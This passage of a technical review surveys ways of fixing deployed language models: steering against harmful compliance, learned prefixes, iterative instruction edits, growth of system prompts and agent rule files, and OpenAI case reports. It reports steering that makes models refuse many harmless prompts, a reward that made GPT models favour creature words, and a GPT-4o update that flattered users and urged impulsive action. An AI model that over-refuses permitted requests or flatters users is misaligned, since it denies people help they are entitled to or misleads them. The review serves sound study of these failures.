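| Plain penalty | 23% | 67% | 82.8% | 64.5% |
| SAE penalty | 25% | 78% | 82.9% | 64.6% |

Both penalties kept the old SAE usable and improved accuracy, so on this task there was no trade-off between learning and keeping the model interpretable. The SAE penalty preserved more of the original features than the plain penalty did, but improved accuracy only marginally more. Its accuracy advantage was larger on photographs of wild animals, which the original model classified very poorly.

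Nobody has tested these penalties over a series of fixes, and the developer would have to choose which version to measure the change from. Measuring from the previous version each time lets small changes add up, as regressions do. Always measuring from the original version keeps the old tools valid, but it also penalises every earlier correction that moved the activations. The SAE penalty also discourages adding concepts that the original model never had, which some fixes may need.

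The remaining option is to leave the weights unchanged and add relevant retrieved pages to the prompt. Mousavi and colleagues compared this approach with further training. For their largest Llama model, retrieval from the full collection matched the best trained version on well-known subjects, at 63% recall, and beat it on less common ones, 55% to 47%. Existing SAEs and probes still match the model's weights, although the added text can produce activations unlike those the developer used to build these tools.

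## Experiments with steering and written instructions

A model's behaviour can be just as hard to predict with steering, learned prefixes or written rules in use as it is after a change to its weights. These fixes seem the easiest to inspect and undo because they leave the weights unchanged, but users interact with the model while the fixes are active.

### Steering around known failures

*PatchBench* contains only harmful requests that a model answered. Canesse and colleagues put 15,314 requests to each of eight open models and collected 122,512 replies. A classifier flagged 6,380 replies that seemed to give harmful help, and a language model ranked these by harmfulness. The researchers then read the top 200 for each model and kept 50.

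They give each fix two scores. The *correction* score is the share of the 20 harmful prompts (the original request and its 19 variants) that the fixed model refuses. The *preservation* score is the share of the ten harmless neighbours that it does not refuse.

All four methods they tested push the activations $h$ along a direction $r$ associated with refusing. AST does this on every prompt. CAST does it only when a gate opens:

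$$h' = h + \alpha\, g(h)\, r .$$

Here $g(h)$ is 1 if the activations are close enough to a pattern learned from harmful prompts, and 0 otherwise. AlphaSteer multiplies the activations by a matrix fitted to produce $r$ on harmful prompts and almost zero on harmless ones. AdaSteer uses two directions, one for refusal and one for harmfulness, and calculates the strength of each from the prompt. The table gives correction, then preservation, in per cent.

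| Model | No steering | AST | CAST | AlphaSteer | AdaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 40.1 / 98.6 | 95.6 / 66.8 | 82.5 / 82.4 | 92.5 / 94.2 | 87.9 / 84.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.2 / 99.2 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 67.5 / 91.4 | 73.2 / 95.8 | 77.2 / 96.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2 / 97.1 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 81.5 / 70.8 | 87.7 / 73.8 | 88.5 / 65.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 / 98.8 | 87.1 / 28.4 | 58.5 / 76.8 | 65.8 / 94.8 | 87.6 / 86.7 |
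| Llama 4 Scout | 18.0 / 98.6 | 62.5 / 94.5 | 44.6 / 94.6 | 79.7 / 74.8 | 73.6 / 84.2 |

With AST, Gemma refused nearly three quarters of the harmless prompts that resembled the harmful request. AlphaSteer was much more selective on three of the four small models, but on Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion weights, it refused more harmless prompts than any other method, while AST refused very few. A developer therefore can't infer a method's side effects on one model from its side effects on another. The type of mistake also varied between models. The harmless prompts that CAST refused mostly had the same structure as the harmful request on Llama 3.1, and the same vocabulary on Gemma.

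The unsteered models already refused 18 to 40% of the harmful prompts, so their behaviour around each failure was irregular before any fix. Each model had 1,000 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones across fifty failures, and counting exceptions to the rule "refuse the harmful, answer the harmless" measures this irregularity. By this count, AlphaSteer made Qwen more systematic, reducing its exceptions from about 606 to about 104. AST also reduced Gemma's exceptions, from about 824 to 487, but mainly by moving the model towards a bad rule, "refuse everything", to which the steered Gemma had only 271 exceptions.

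A general benchmark can miss this. With CAST, the score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, fell by only 0.07 points on Llama 3.1 and 0.52 on Gemma, while preservation fell by 26.3 and 22.0 points. Exam questions rarely resemble harmful requests, so the gate presumably stayed shut. If the gate opened on one exam question in 1,000, the score could fall by at most 0.1 points, even if the gate also opened on a quarter of the harmless neighbours.

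The scores stayed nearly level mainly with CAST. On the four small models, the other methods lost between 2.5 and 21.6 points on MMLU, sometimes with little harm near the failures. On Mistral, for example, AdaSteer preserved 96% of the harmless neighbours but lost almost 12 points on MMLU. Developers need both tests because either one alone can miss damage.

None of the conditions in *PatchBench* stacks several fixes. Each method has one setting per model, fitted on a large set of prompts and tested on all fifty failures, so it is closer to one broad fix than to fifty narrow ones. Canesse and colleagues leave the build-up of regressions across many fixes to future work. This build-up could matter even if each fix rarely misfires. If fifty separate gates each opened wrongly on 1% of harmless prompts, independently, at least one would open on about 39% of those prompts, since $1 - 0.99^{50}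 \approx 0.39$.

### A learned prefix

Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, tested a fix that lies between steering and a written rule. A language model turns each token of a prompt into a vector before its first layer. The researchers place fifty extra vectors in front of these and train only the extra ones. For Llama 2, this *prefix* $P$ has about 200,000 numbers, or 0.003% of the size of the model. Training first minimises

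$$\mathcal{L}(P) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log p_\theta\left(y \mid [P; E_x]\right),$$

where $E_x$ contains the vectors of the prompt $x$, $y$ is the reply of a safer reference model, and the weights $\theta$ stay fixed. A second stage trains the prefix to make the safer reply more likely relative to the original model's own reply.

This worked well for a single fault. The rate of toxic text on difficult prompts fell from 92.5% to 18.3% for Llama 2 and from 85.8% to 23.3% for Llama 3, and neither model lost more than 0.6 points on MMLU. Aya 23 improved most, from 88.3% to 1.7%, but lost 5.4 points on MMLU. Perplexity rose in all three models, including from 8.2 to 13.9 in Llama 3.

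A prefix against gender bias had a side effect that these scores don't measure. The researchers asked a Vicuna model to continue one sentence about a friend who likes grey and another about a friend who likes collecting. The original model wrote about shades of grey and about stamps. With the prefix, it began both continuations with the same stock description of a sociable friend who enjoys travelling. The explicit bias score fell from 0.31 to zero because the model no longer wrote "he" or "she". In these examples, however, it had also stopped responding to the prompt, which made it easier to predict but less useful.

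Arif and colleagues also applied fixes one after another, which few studies of behaviour fixes do. They corrected Llama 2 for toxicity, then for gender bias, then for answering harmful requests. They either kept training the same prefix or froze each finished prefix and added another.

| Fixes applied to Llama 2 | Toxic rate | Explicit gender bias | Safe replies to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
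| None | 100% | 0.66 | 10% |
| Toxicity only | 43% | 0.70 | not reported |
| Toxicity, then bias, in one prefix | 58% | 0.03 | not reported |
| All three, in one prefix | 85% | 0.18 | 94% |
| All three, as stacked prefixes | 93% | 0.22 | 100% |
| All three, trained separately and averaged | 99% | 0.56 | 8% |

The newest fix worked each time, but the older ones faded. The first fix lowered the toxic rate by 57 percentage points. After the third fix, 15 points of that reduction remained with a single prefix and 7 with concatenated prefixes. The two-fix test was also run with half of the second round's examples taken from the first, to preserve the earlier fix, but the toxic rate was 58% either way. The paper nevertheless concludes that concatenating prefixes combines fixes for several risks, which its results contradict. The experiments covered only one small model from 2023 and one order of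 fixes, so newer models may do better.

These prefixes are also harder to undo than they seem. When one prefix holds all three fixes, a developer can't remove one fix without removing the others. A developer can remove stacked prefixes separately, but each was trained with the earlier ones in place, so deleting the first changes the conditions under which the others work. No one can read the prefixes either, because even when training starts from the vectors of an ordinary sentence such as "Generate safe responses", it changes them to values that need not correspond to any words.

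### Ten rounds of written fixes

Written rules at least stay readable. *Trace2Skill* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied *skills*, folders of written instructions that tell an AI agent how to do a certain kind of task. In the main experiments, the agent edits spreadsheets. After each attempt, a language model examines what happened and proposes a change to the instructions.

Normally, *Trace2Skill* merges all these proposals at once. For comparison, the researchers also added fixes one at a time over ten rounds. Each round considered the five proposals with support from the most attempts. For each proposal $p$, they measured the pass rate on 32 validation tasks in two ways:

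$$\Delta^+ = \text{acc}(S + p) - \text{acc}(S), \qquad \Delta^- = \text{acc}(S + P) - \text{acc}(S + P \setminus p).$$

$S$ is the current set of instructions and $P$ is the full batch of new proposals. The first number is how much the proposal helps by itself, and the second is how much worse the batch does without it. They discarded any proposal with a negative number and added the remaining one with the highest sum.

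Even with this selection, accuracy rose for a few rounds and then stalled below the level reached by merging everything. At one step, 57 tasks went from failing to passing and 21 went from passing to failing. At another, the added fix repaired 26 tasks and broke 46, so the instructions got worse even though every fix had passed its check.

The count excluded the tasks that prompted the fixes, so by design all the breakages and repairs fell outside the targeted cases. When the researchers looked more closely, they found that most of the repaired tasks involved the behaviour that the new instruction addressed, while the broken ones were usually unrelated to it. An instruction to recalculate formulas, for instance, becomes part of what the agent reads on every task, including tasks without formulas.

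Some of the breakages may be due to chance. The agent often takes more than thirty steps on a task, and with the original human-written instructions its pass rate had a standard deviation of 8 points across three runs. If there were eighty tasks that the agent passed half the time, two runs with identical instructions would differ on about forty of them, and about twenty of those would look like breakages. The 21 breakages could therefore be mostly noise, but 46 would be much harder to explain that way. Running the unchanged instructions twice would show how many results change by chance.

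Accuracy also levelled off because many of the additions to the instructions repeated earlier ones. Rounds 1 and 6 both added guidance on recalculating and checking, rounds 2 and 9 dealt with the structure of the workbook, and four other rounds dealt with formatting, types or dates.

Among 323 proposals from one run, 55% supported recalculating formulas and confirming the result, and 43% supported reading the output back before submitting it. Many separate failures therefore had the same remedy, so one general procedure could replace dozens of narrow rules. The merged instructions kept such procedures in the main document and moved rare cases to 13 reference files, which the agent opens only when it needs them.

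Merging also tended to do better than repeatedly editing the instructions. With the larger of two Qwen models, it reached 65.8% on the spreadsheet tasks, compared with 61.8% for one edit per failed attempt, although run-to-run variation could explain the gap. The difference was clearer on competition mathematics, where the smaller model solved 83.3% of the problems without instructions, 88.3% with merged instructions and 68.3% with instructions edited after every four attempts. As with edits to a weight matrix, considering all the corrections together can avoid conflicts that arise from making them one at a time.

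### Checking a fix before accepting it

If a new instruction can break unrelated tasks, a developer needs to know which tasks to retest. In *SYNAPSE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapt a method from software testing. Their system splits a skill into separate instructions, identifies actions and conditions, and works out which instructions follow or depend on one another. The agent reports which instructions it used on each test. When it fails, another language model proposes a change to the instructions involved, and the system leaves the wording of the others unchanged.

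The system then runs the changed skill on the failures that the fix should repair and on tests that it might break, including every test on which the agent reported using the edited instruction or a closely related one. Breaking a test lowers the fix's ranking but does not rule it out. The system tries up to four of the best fixes on a separate validation set and accepts the top one only if it passes more tests there than the current skill.

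One skill for answering questions about scanned documents told the agent to leave out units unless the question asked for them. Given a turnover printed as "41,809.82 crores", the agent answered "41,809.82", which is too small by a factor of ten million. Similar failures led to a new wording that told the agent to keep a unit printed as part of the value. The change fixed the two failures that prompted it but caused an error on a question about a receipt, where the agent now put a comma after "Pounds". The agent had not reported using the edited instruction on that question, so the system retested it only because the agent had used a neighbouring instruction. The system still accepted the fix because of the gains on the validation set.

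The error is trivial, but it shows that a fix can change other behaviour even when the rest of the text stays the same. Another fix corrected a page number and two other answers but broke six, so the system ranked it below every fix that repaired more answers than it broke. Li and colleagues also cite a study of three skill libraries in which regressions cancelled 59% of the gains.

This kind of checking seems to help. With GPT-6 Sol as the agent, accuracy on 374 new document questions rose from 77.5% to 90.6%, compared with 86.1% for instructions written by *Trace2Skill*. Synapse also did better in the other five combinations of model and task. In another test, the researchers let the language model rewrite the text more freely and checked each fix only on tests the skill was failing. Accuracy with GPT-6 Sol then fell to 88.0%, even though this version had passed 51 of the 53 validation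 tests, one more than the full system. One validation test is enough for a fix to be accepted, so a fix can get through by luck.

No run accepted more than three fixes, so these results provide little evidence about the effects of a fiftieth. The acceptance rule also limits the length of a series, because each accepted fix must raise the recorded number of passed validation tests by at least one. With a fixed set of 53 tests, fifty fixes could be accepted only if the original instructions failed at least fifty tests. A developer who wants a longer series must use a larger test set or replace the set along the way, and replacing it gives up the guarantee that the recorded score never falls.

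### Many rules at once

Rules can also fail just because there are many of them. If a model follows each of fifty rules 99% of the time, independently, it follows all fifty only 61% of the time. Few requests call for all fifty, but the model still has to recognise which ones apply.

The benchmark IFScale (Jaroslawicz et al., 2025) measures how well models follow many instructions at once, using a simple task. A model must write a business report that includes every keyword on a list, and each keyword counts as one instruction. With 500 keywords, the best of twenty models included only 68% of them, and the models tended to favour instructions that came earlier in the list. Those models are more than a year old, and current ones may handle longer lists. Keywords are also easier to combine than behaviour rules, because including one rarely prevents the model from including another, while rules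 such as "be brief" and "always explain the risks" can conflict in a single reply.

A fifty-first rule could therefore make the medical assistant follow the first fifty less reliably, even if it contradicts none of them. Moving rare cases into files that the assistant opens when needed lets it handle fewer rules at once, but it then has to recognise when to open a file.

### Reading a rule and predicting its effect

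An instruction with a clear aim can reduce toxicity in one model and increase it in another, so its effect can't be predicted from its wording alone. Arif and colleagues compared their learned prefix with the plain instruction "Generate safe responses." The instruction lowered Llama 2's toxic rate from 92.5% to 83.1%, but raised Llama 3's from 85.8% to 89.1% and Aya 23's from 88.3% to 90.3%. A second set of runs showed the same pattern.

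Longer and more careful instructions have the same problem. In Ni and colleagues' tests, Anthropic's official spreadsheet skill raised the larger Qwen model's pass rate from 27.7% to 48.3% but lowered the smaller model's from 19.0% to 9.7%. A company that switches its assistant to a cheaper model can get quite different behaviour from the same rules.

A sensible rule may also fail to correct the fault it describes. Synapse tested 37 fixes in two recorded runs, and 18 of them repaired none of the failures that had prompted them. One was an instruction to return several rows only if there was a tie, but the agent still gave two names when asked for the single highest entry in a table.

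Sometimes a written rule rests on a wrong diagnosis. Ni and colleagues compared a language model's explanations of 33 failed attempts when it read only the log and when it could also open the files and try out a correction. The two explanations clearly disagreed about the cause or the remedy in 18 cases and strongly agreed in only four. With only the log, the model often blamed an error message that had little to do with the failure. A rule based on such an explanation would look reasonable in a system prompt, and later readers could not tell that it addressed the wrong cause.

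A developer could measure this gap directly by having someone read each new rule and predict, before the tests are run, which results will change. None of these experiments did so. Someone who reads the rule "Do not withdraw medical advice because the user objects" has good reason to expect the assistant to stand by its advice about fainting, but much less idea of what it will do when the user correctly objects that it has misread their age.

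## Surveys of rules in deployed prompts and instruction files

Ni and colleagues added written fixes for ten rounds, but teams that use AI systems daily have edited their instructions for months or years. Many old versions are public, so researchers can check whether rules accumulate and whether anyone removes them. Many of these rules look like fixes. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, the programmer Willison (2025) suggests that a system prompt often amounts to a list of things the model used to do before its developer told it not to.

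### Following single instructions

Programmers who use AI coding agents often keep a file of standing instructions, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, in the project's repository. The agent reads this file before starting work. In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, Chakrabarti (2026) tracked 247,694 instructions through the version histories of 1,867 public repositories.

Every saved change to the file, or *commit*, creates a new version. Chakrabarti split each version into single instructions and matched them with those in the previous version, allowing for small changes in wording. He counted an instruction as dead if it had no match in the next version. In a hand-checked sample, the procedure made no false matches and missed about 7% of the true ones.

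On average, the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over the file's lifetime. A minority of fast-growing files accounts for much of this increase. The median file grew by only about 19%, and 27% of repositories lost instructions. At the last recorded version, the median file had 39 instructions.

About half of the tracked instructions had disappeared by the end of the tracking period. Two thirds of those were removed in mass rewrites, which Chakrabarti defines as commits that remove at least three quarters of a file's instructions. Maintainers deleted only about one instruction in six individually. Of the instructions they later added back, 60% had been removed in a mass rewrite, so some of these rewrites probably cut rules that people still needed.

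Fifty-two files had enough history to compare ten commits on either side of a mass rewrite. For a file with 100 instructions just before the rewrite, the medians correspond to 79 instructions ten commits earlier, 27 just after and 39 ten commits later. Chakrabarti describes the regrowth as faster than the original growth, which is true in percentage terms, but such a file gained 21 instructions in the ten commits before the rewrite and 12 in the ten after it.

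### Why old rules survive

For individual deletions, Chakrabarti estimated the *deletion hazard*, the chance that someone deletes an instruction at a given commit if it has survived until then. The best-fitting of five curves was

$$h(a) = 0.072\,e^{-0.222a},$$

where $a$ is the instruction's age in commits. The hazard halves about every three commits. Multiplying the chances of surviving each commit gives the chance that nobody ever deletes the instruction individually:

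$$\prod_{a=1}^{\infty}\bigl(1-h(a)\bigr) \approx 0.745 .$$

If the hazard stayed at 7.2% per commit, only about 2% of instructions would survive fifty commits. Because the hazard falls quickly, about three quarters would stay in the file until someone rewrote the file.

Chakrabarti's explanation is that people forget why they added a rule, which makes it risky to delete. If two of the medical assistant's rules prevent the same fault, deleting either one alone changes nothing, so both look useless, but deleting both brings the fault back. A developer relying only on tests would have to try every subset of the rules to exclude all such cases, and 39 rules have about 550 billion subsets. Someone who knows why each rule exists can skip most of these tests.

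Chakrabarti uses the term *catastrophic remembering* for what happens when maintainers keep rules they should delete because nobody recalls the reasons for them, and the file grows until the agent can no longer work with it. The evidence that files grow is stronger than the evidence that they become unusable. In 1,018 short descriptions of mass rewrites, programmers mentioned excessive length 5% of the time and never said that the file had stopped working.

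People were less likely to delete an instruction the older it was, which counts against some other explanations. If instructions mostly went out of date, this deletion hazard would rise with age. People also deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's, which makes sense if authors remember the reasons for them longest. Maintainers of larger files gave each instruction somewhat less attention, but the hazard still fell with age after a correction for file size.

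Older rules may also be less likely to be deleted because bad rules are removed early and nobody has a reason to delete the good ones that remain. This explanation is harder to exclude. Chakrabarti rejects it because a standard model of this process fitted the data much worse than the forgetting curve. With a second estimation method, however, the two scored 0.54 and 0.66 on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit. Some old rules may therefore survive because they work, so a long file has not necessarily been neglected.

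### Writing down the reason

Chakrabarti tested whether recorded reasons help by having a language model, the maintainer, discover hidden rules. The tasks came from IFEval, a benchmark of requests with rules that a program can check, such as using no commas. In each round, a second model answered a request with the maintainer's instructions in its prompt, and the program checked the answer against two of the hidden rules. The maintainer was told only the type of failure, such as the wrong number of sentences, and could then add or delete instructions. Each round used a new maintainer with no memory of earlier rounds.

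In one version of the experiment, the maintainer attached a comment to every instruction, recording the failure that prompted it, a guess at the hidden condition, what would refute that guess and what earlier attempts had ruled out. The next maintainer could read the comments, but the model answering the request could not. After 51 rounds on 184 tasks, prompts without comments contained 6.6 instructions on average, while those with comments contained 2.2, the same number as the reference instructions. Both groups satisfied 44.0% of the conditions.

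Comments thus let maintainers write much shorter prompts with equal compliance, but compliance was low. The reference instructions satisfied about 86% of the conditions, so neither group of maintainers worked out all the rules. A prompt of two to seven instructions is also much simpler than a file of 39. The benefit depended on the content of the comments, and free-form notes brought almost none of it. Maintainers who read comments from unrelated tasks shortened their prompts just as much, but the share of conditions they satisfied was five percentage points lower.

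Chakrabarti also tried the idea on 11 real instruction files, taken from just before a mass rewrite. One model used each project's history to reconstruct the reasons for the instructions, and another pruned the files with or without those reasons as comments. An agent then attempted 37 later tasks with each version, and two other models judged how well it followed the instructions in the rewritten file.

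| Version of the file | Average number of instructions | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rewrite | 111.4 | 42.1% |
| After the actual rewrite | 27.4 | 37.5% |
| Pruned by a model without comments | 104.7 | 37.6% |
| Pruned by a model with comments | 92.4 | 44.2% |

When the model had comments, it deleted more instructions, and the agent followed the remaining rules better. But the agent followed the rewritten file's instructions better when given the full old file than when given the short rewritten one. The choice of tasks may explain part of this, since the sample excluded tasks in which the agent with the old file followed none of the instructions. Still, the result does not suggest that length was the main problem for these agents.

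Few maintainers record their reasons. Only 0.9% of the instructions contained a phrase such as "because" or "so that". The medical assistant's developer could usefully explain in a comment that they added the rule about objections after the assistant dropped its advice about fainting, and that they can remove it once a new model passes the same test without it.

### Longer system prompts

Chakrabarti's results cover instruction files for coding agents, not the system prompts of finished products, most of which companies keep secret. In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected leaked or disclosed prompts from 88 commercial AI products. Average prompt length rose from about 9,000 characters in 2024 to over 30,000 in 2025. The number of *protective* instructions, which promote user interests such as honesty, privacy or safety, rose from 15.0 to 38.4 per product.

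These averages compare different products, because each product contributes one prompt and the researchers grouped the products by release date. The average could rise simply because companies that write long prompts released more of the later products. The density of protective instructions also fell from about 1.7 to at most 1.3 per thousand characters, which means other text grew faster.

*AISPA* also makes a smaller comparison that comes closer to tracking individual products. Over six generations of each company's main chatbot, protective instructions rose from 26 to 81 for Anthropic, from 25 to 83 for OpenAI and from 5 to 21 for xAI. Prompt length depends heavily on which leaked copy the researchers use. For Claude Opus 4.6, one copy has 102,000 characters and another has 237,000, because the longer one includes full descriptions of the model's tools. The two copies differ by a factor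 of 2.3, while average prompt length across products rose by a factor of about 3.3.

Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, collected 407 leaked, reconstructed or published prompts from 62 companies and used a program to sort each block of text by its main purpose. About 58% of the words dealt with tools and procedures, and about 5% with safety policy. These shares are approximate, since the program categorised only 35 of 48 sampled blocks correctly.

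The researchers compared Anthropic's published prompt with a leaked one for each of five Claude models. The published prompts averaged 3,080 words, with 34.5% on safety and 17.1% on tools. The leaked ones averaged 20,215 words, with 8.9% on safety and 57.2% on tools. The leaked prompts still contained more safety text, roughly 1,800 words compared with 1,060. Four of the leaked prompts contained 76 to 94% of the published wording, but the fifth contained only 38%, so that pair may not be a close match.

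Much of a long prompt is therefore a manual for tools, which can be long without being disordered. Even a two-sentence prompt can contradict itself. Patsakis and colleagues looked for possible contradictions in 407 prompts and found that 286 called for both brevity and thoroughness, while 85 told the model both to ask clarifying questions and not to ask them. These instructions need not conflict, since a developer may want short answers to simple questions and thorough answers to hard ones.

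The researchers also counted *rot-risk* markers, which are details that can go out of date, such as dates, web addresses, version numbers and model names. The prompt for Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork contained 922 of them, but 753 were mentions of just 15 model names. The count doesn't show whether any of these details are already out of date.

### Rules that come and go

Anthropic's published prompts, dated from July 2024 onwards, give a better record of removals than leaks do. Between one published Sonnet prompt and the next, Patsakis and colleagues counted an average of 1,319 words added or removed and a net change of 362 words. Anthropic must therefore have removed an average of at least $(1{,}319-362)/2$, or about 480, words per update. For Opus, the minimum is about 420. Rewording a sentence counts as both a removal and an addition, so many of these words may not come from deleted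 rules.

A series of leaked Claude prompts changed by 15,049 words per step, more than ten times as much. The researchers treat this as evidence that the leaked record is unstable, since one leak may include the tool descriptions and the next may omit them. Anyone who counted fixes from the leaks would greatly overestimate how often Anthropic changes its rules.

Flavio's *What I learned reading Claude's system prompts* reports that the published Opus prompt grew from about 350 words in July 2024 to about 3,680 in April 2026, then shrank to about 3,230 by July. Flavio also relays Anthropic's account of changes to its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic found that the instructions in the agent's prompt conflicted, removed over 80% of them and saw no clear drop on its coding tests. Those tests could have missed changes in other behaviour.

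A style rule that is obsolete for one model can still be useful for another. The Opus 4.6 prompt of 5 February 2026 banned the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", but the Opus 4.7 prompt of 16 April did not. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, presumes that the new model no longer had the habit of using them. By September, the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, which belongs to a different line of models, contained the same ban, with the explanation that such words sound disingenuous.

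Another line in the Opus 4.6 prompt stated that Donald Trump was president. Without it, the model tended to deny this, because its reliable knowledge ended too early. Opus 4.7 had reliable knowledge up to January 2026, and Anthropic dropped the line. Anyone could work out when that line would become unnecessary, but the ban on "genuinely" came without a reason, so a developer can't tell from the rule alone when it is safe to delete.

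A rule can also disappear from the published prompt but stay in the product. The Fable 5 prompt told the model how to warn an abusive user before ending a conversation, but the Fable 5.1 prompt doesn't mention this. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, asked Fable 5.1 about it, and the model replied that the rules were in a separate, unpublished block of instructions. This is only the model's account, but Anthropic acknowledges on its *System prompts* page that the public record is incomplete. For current models, it publishes one version of the core prompt, which is used in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions.

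### Checking behaviour against a public list

Even an incomplete public list helps outsiders check a model's behaviour. Willison keeps Anthropic's published prompts in a public repository with a separate history for each model line, so anyone can see which words changed between versions. If a chatbot starts refusing a type of request, a user can check whether a relevant rule appeared at the same time.

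Dates can also help people recover the reason for a rule. Fable 5.1's prompt contains a long new section against reproducing song lyrics. Anthropic added it within days of news that two music publishers were suing the company over lyrics in its training data, and Willison doubts this was a coincidence. A later maintainer who knows about the lawsuit can better judge when it would be safe to relax the rule.

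Outsiders can also use a published rule to predict a model's behaviour and then test the prediction. The same section forbids drawing well-known characters and gives the example of a parent asking for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. Willison sent the model that request. It declined to draw Sonic and offered a skateboarding axolotl instead, almost exactly as in the example. The rule clearly affected the reply, but the model could have copied its answer from the prompt, so a better test would use a character that the prompt doesn't describe.

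## Case reports from deployed assistants

A public prompt shows that a developer added a rule, but it seldom shows what had gone wrong. OpenAI has published its account of what caused two faults in ChatGPT: a habit of mentioning goblins and a few days of excessive flattery. Each began with an attempt to improve the assistant's personality.

### The goblin habit

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) follows the first fault from November 2025 to April 2026. After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

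OpenAI did not find these figures especially alarming, and it gives no starting rate. If 4 replies in 10,000 mentioned a goblin before the launch, 11 did afterwards, and a test of a few hundred prompts would probably have found none in either version. A regression count would also have missed the habit, because a reply comparing a dirty oven to a goblin can still give correct advice about cleaning the oven.

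With GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, users and staff noticed many more creatures. This time OpenAI looked at where the mentions came from. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, and the system prompt for one of them, "Nerdy", asked for a playful mentor who would use language to "undercut pretension". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. It therefore had about 78 times as many mentions per reply as the rest of ChatGPT, since

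$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78 .$$

The habit had also grown from one model to the next, which made OpenAI suspect the training. Its coding agent, Codex, compared replies to the same training task that contained the creature words with replies that didn't. The reward that stood out was designed to encourage the playful language of the Nerdy style, but OpenAI had unknowingly made it favour creature words too. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score replies containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than replies without them.

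The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the mentions came from other conversations. OpenAI tracked the habit during training with and without the prompt, and found that the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the Nerdy rate doubled from 2% to 4%, the other rate might have doubled from 0.03% to 0.06%. OpenAI concludes that the habit spread from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour, much as bad advice about cars spread to other subjects in the experiments on emergent misalignment. This is plausible, but something else in the same training could have raised both rates. The placebo method of Ciaperoni and colleagues would test this by training a second copy in the same way without the Nerdy reward, but OpenAI describes no such comparison.

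### How the habit reached the next model

Developers often reuse a model's own replies as examples for later fine-tuning. Once replies with a verbal tic earn a higher reward, more of the reused examples contain it. The next model learns the tic from these examples and produces it more readily, so the tic is rewarded and reinforced more often.

Some invented numbers show how quickly such a loop can work. Let $p_t$ be the share of examples that contain the tic in round $t$, and suppose that a reply with the tic is $w$ times as likely as any other to become an example for the next round. If each model reproduces the share it learned from, then

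$$\frac{p_{t+1}}{1-p_{t+1}} = w\,\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}.$$

With $w = 1.5$ and a starting share of 1%, the tic appears in 7% of examples after five rounds and 37% after ten. If the developer removes the reward after five rounds, $w$ becomes 1 and the share stays at 7%, because each new model still learns from the old examples. To lower it, the developer also has to clean the data.

OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and its fine-tuning examples contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. The search of those examples also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never had a Nerdy setting.

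Staff noticed the habit as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, so OpenAI added a ban to Codex's instructions. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) prints the ban in full. It covers the six creatures and all other animals unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. The ban appeared twice in the same prompt, according to Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'*.

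OpenAI thus took four measures, which act at different points.

| Measure | What it changes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Retiring the Nerdy personality | The system prompts that users can choose | The habit in the models' weights |
| Removing the reward | Later training | Models already trained, and old examples |
| Filtering the training data | Later training | Models already trained |
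| Banning creatures in Codex | GPT-5.5's replies in Codex | GPT-5.5's weights |

The ban only suppresses the behaviour. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the lines about goblins, for users who want it to mention the creatures again. Removing the reward and filtering the data address the cause, but they can only help models trained afterwards, and OpenAI gives no figures for such a model.

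Finding the cause also made the fault easier to describe. The reward for a playful style favoured creature metaphors, which explains the goblins, gremlins, trolls and pigeons together. If OpenAI had only banned "goblin" and "gremlin" in November, the reward would have stayed in place and might well have gone on favouring trolls and pigeons. With this explanation, later maintainers also know that they can delete the ban once a model trained on the filtered data no longer needs it.

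### The flattering update to GPT-4o

The other fault, sycophancy in GPT-4o, appeared and ended within a week. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to the model, which was then ChatGPT's default. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the update was meant to make the assistant's personality more intuitive and effective across a variety of tasks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

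OpenAI first said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Days later, on 2 May, it said that the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial individually, including better use of user feedback and memory, and fresher data. One change was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

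Changes can combine in this way even if none is harmful alone. Suppose training rewards an honest reply six points more than a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 2.5 points. The honest reply still scores 3.5 points higher after any one change and one point higher after any two, but after all three the flattering reply scores 1.5 points higher. A developer who tested only single changes and pairs would miss the problem.

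OpenAI tested the combined model before launch, but none of the tests required for deployment tracked sycophancy. The company also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward used. If users tend to give flattery a thumbs-up, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering, and a trial based on ratings makes that flattery look like an improvement.

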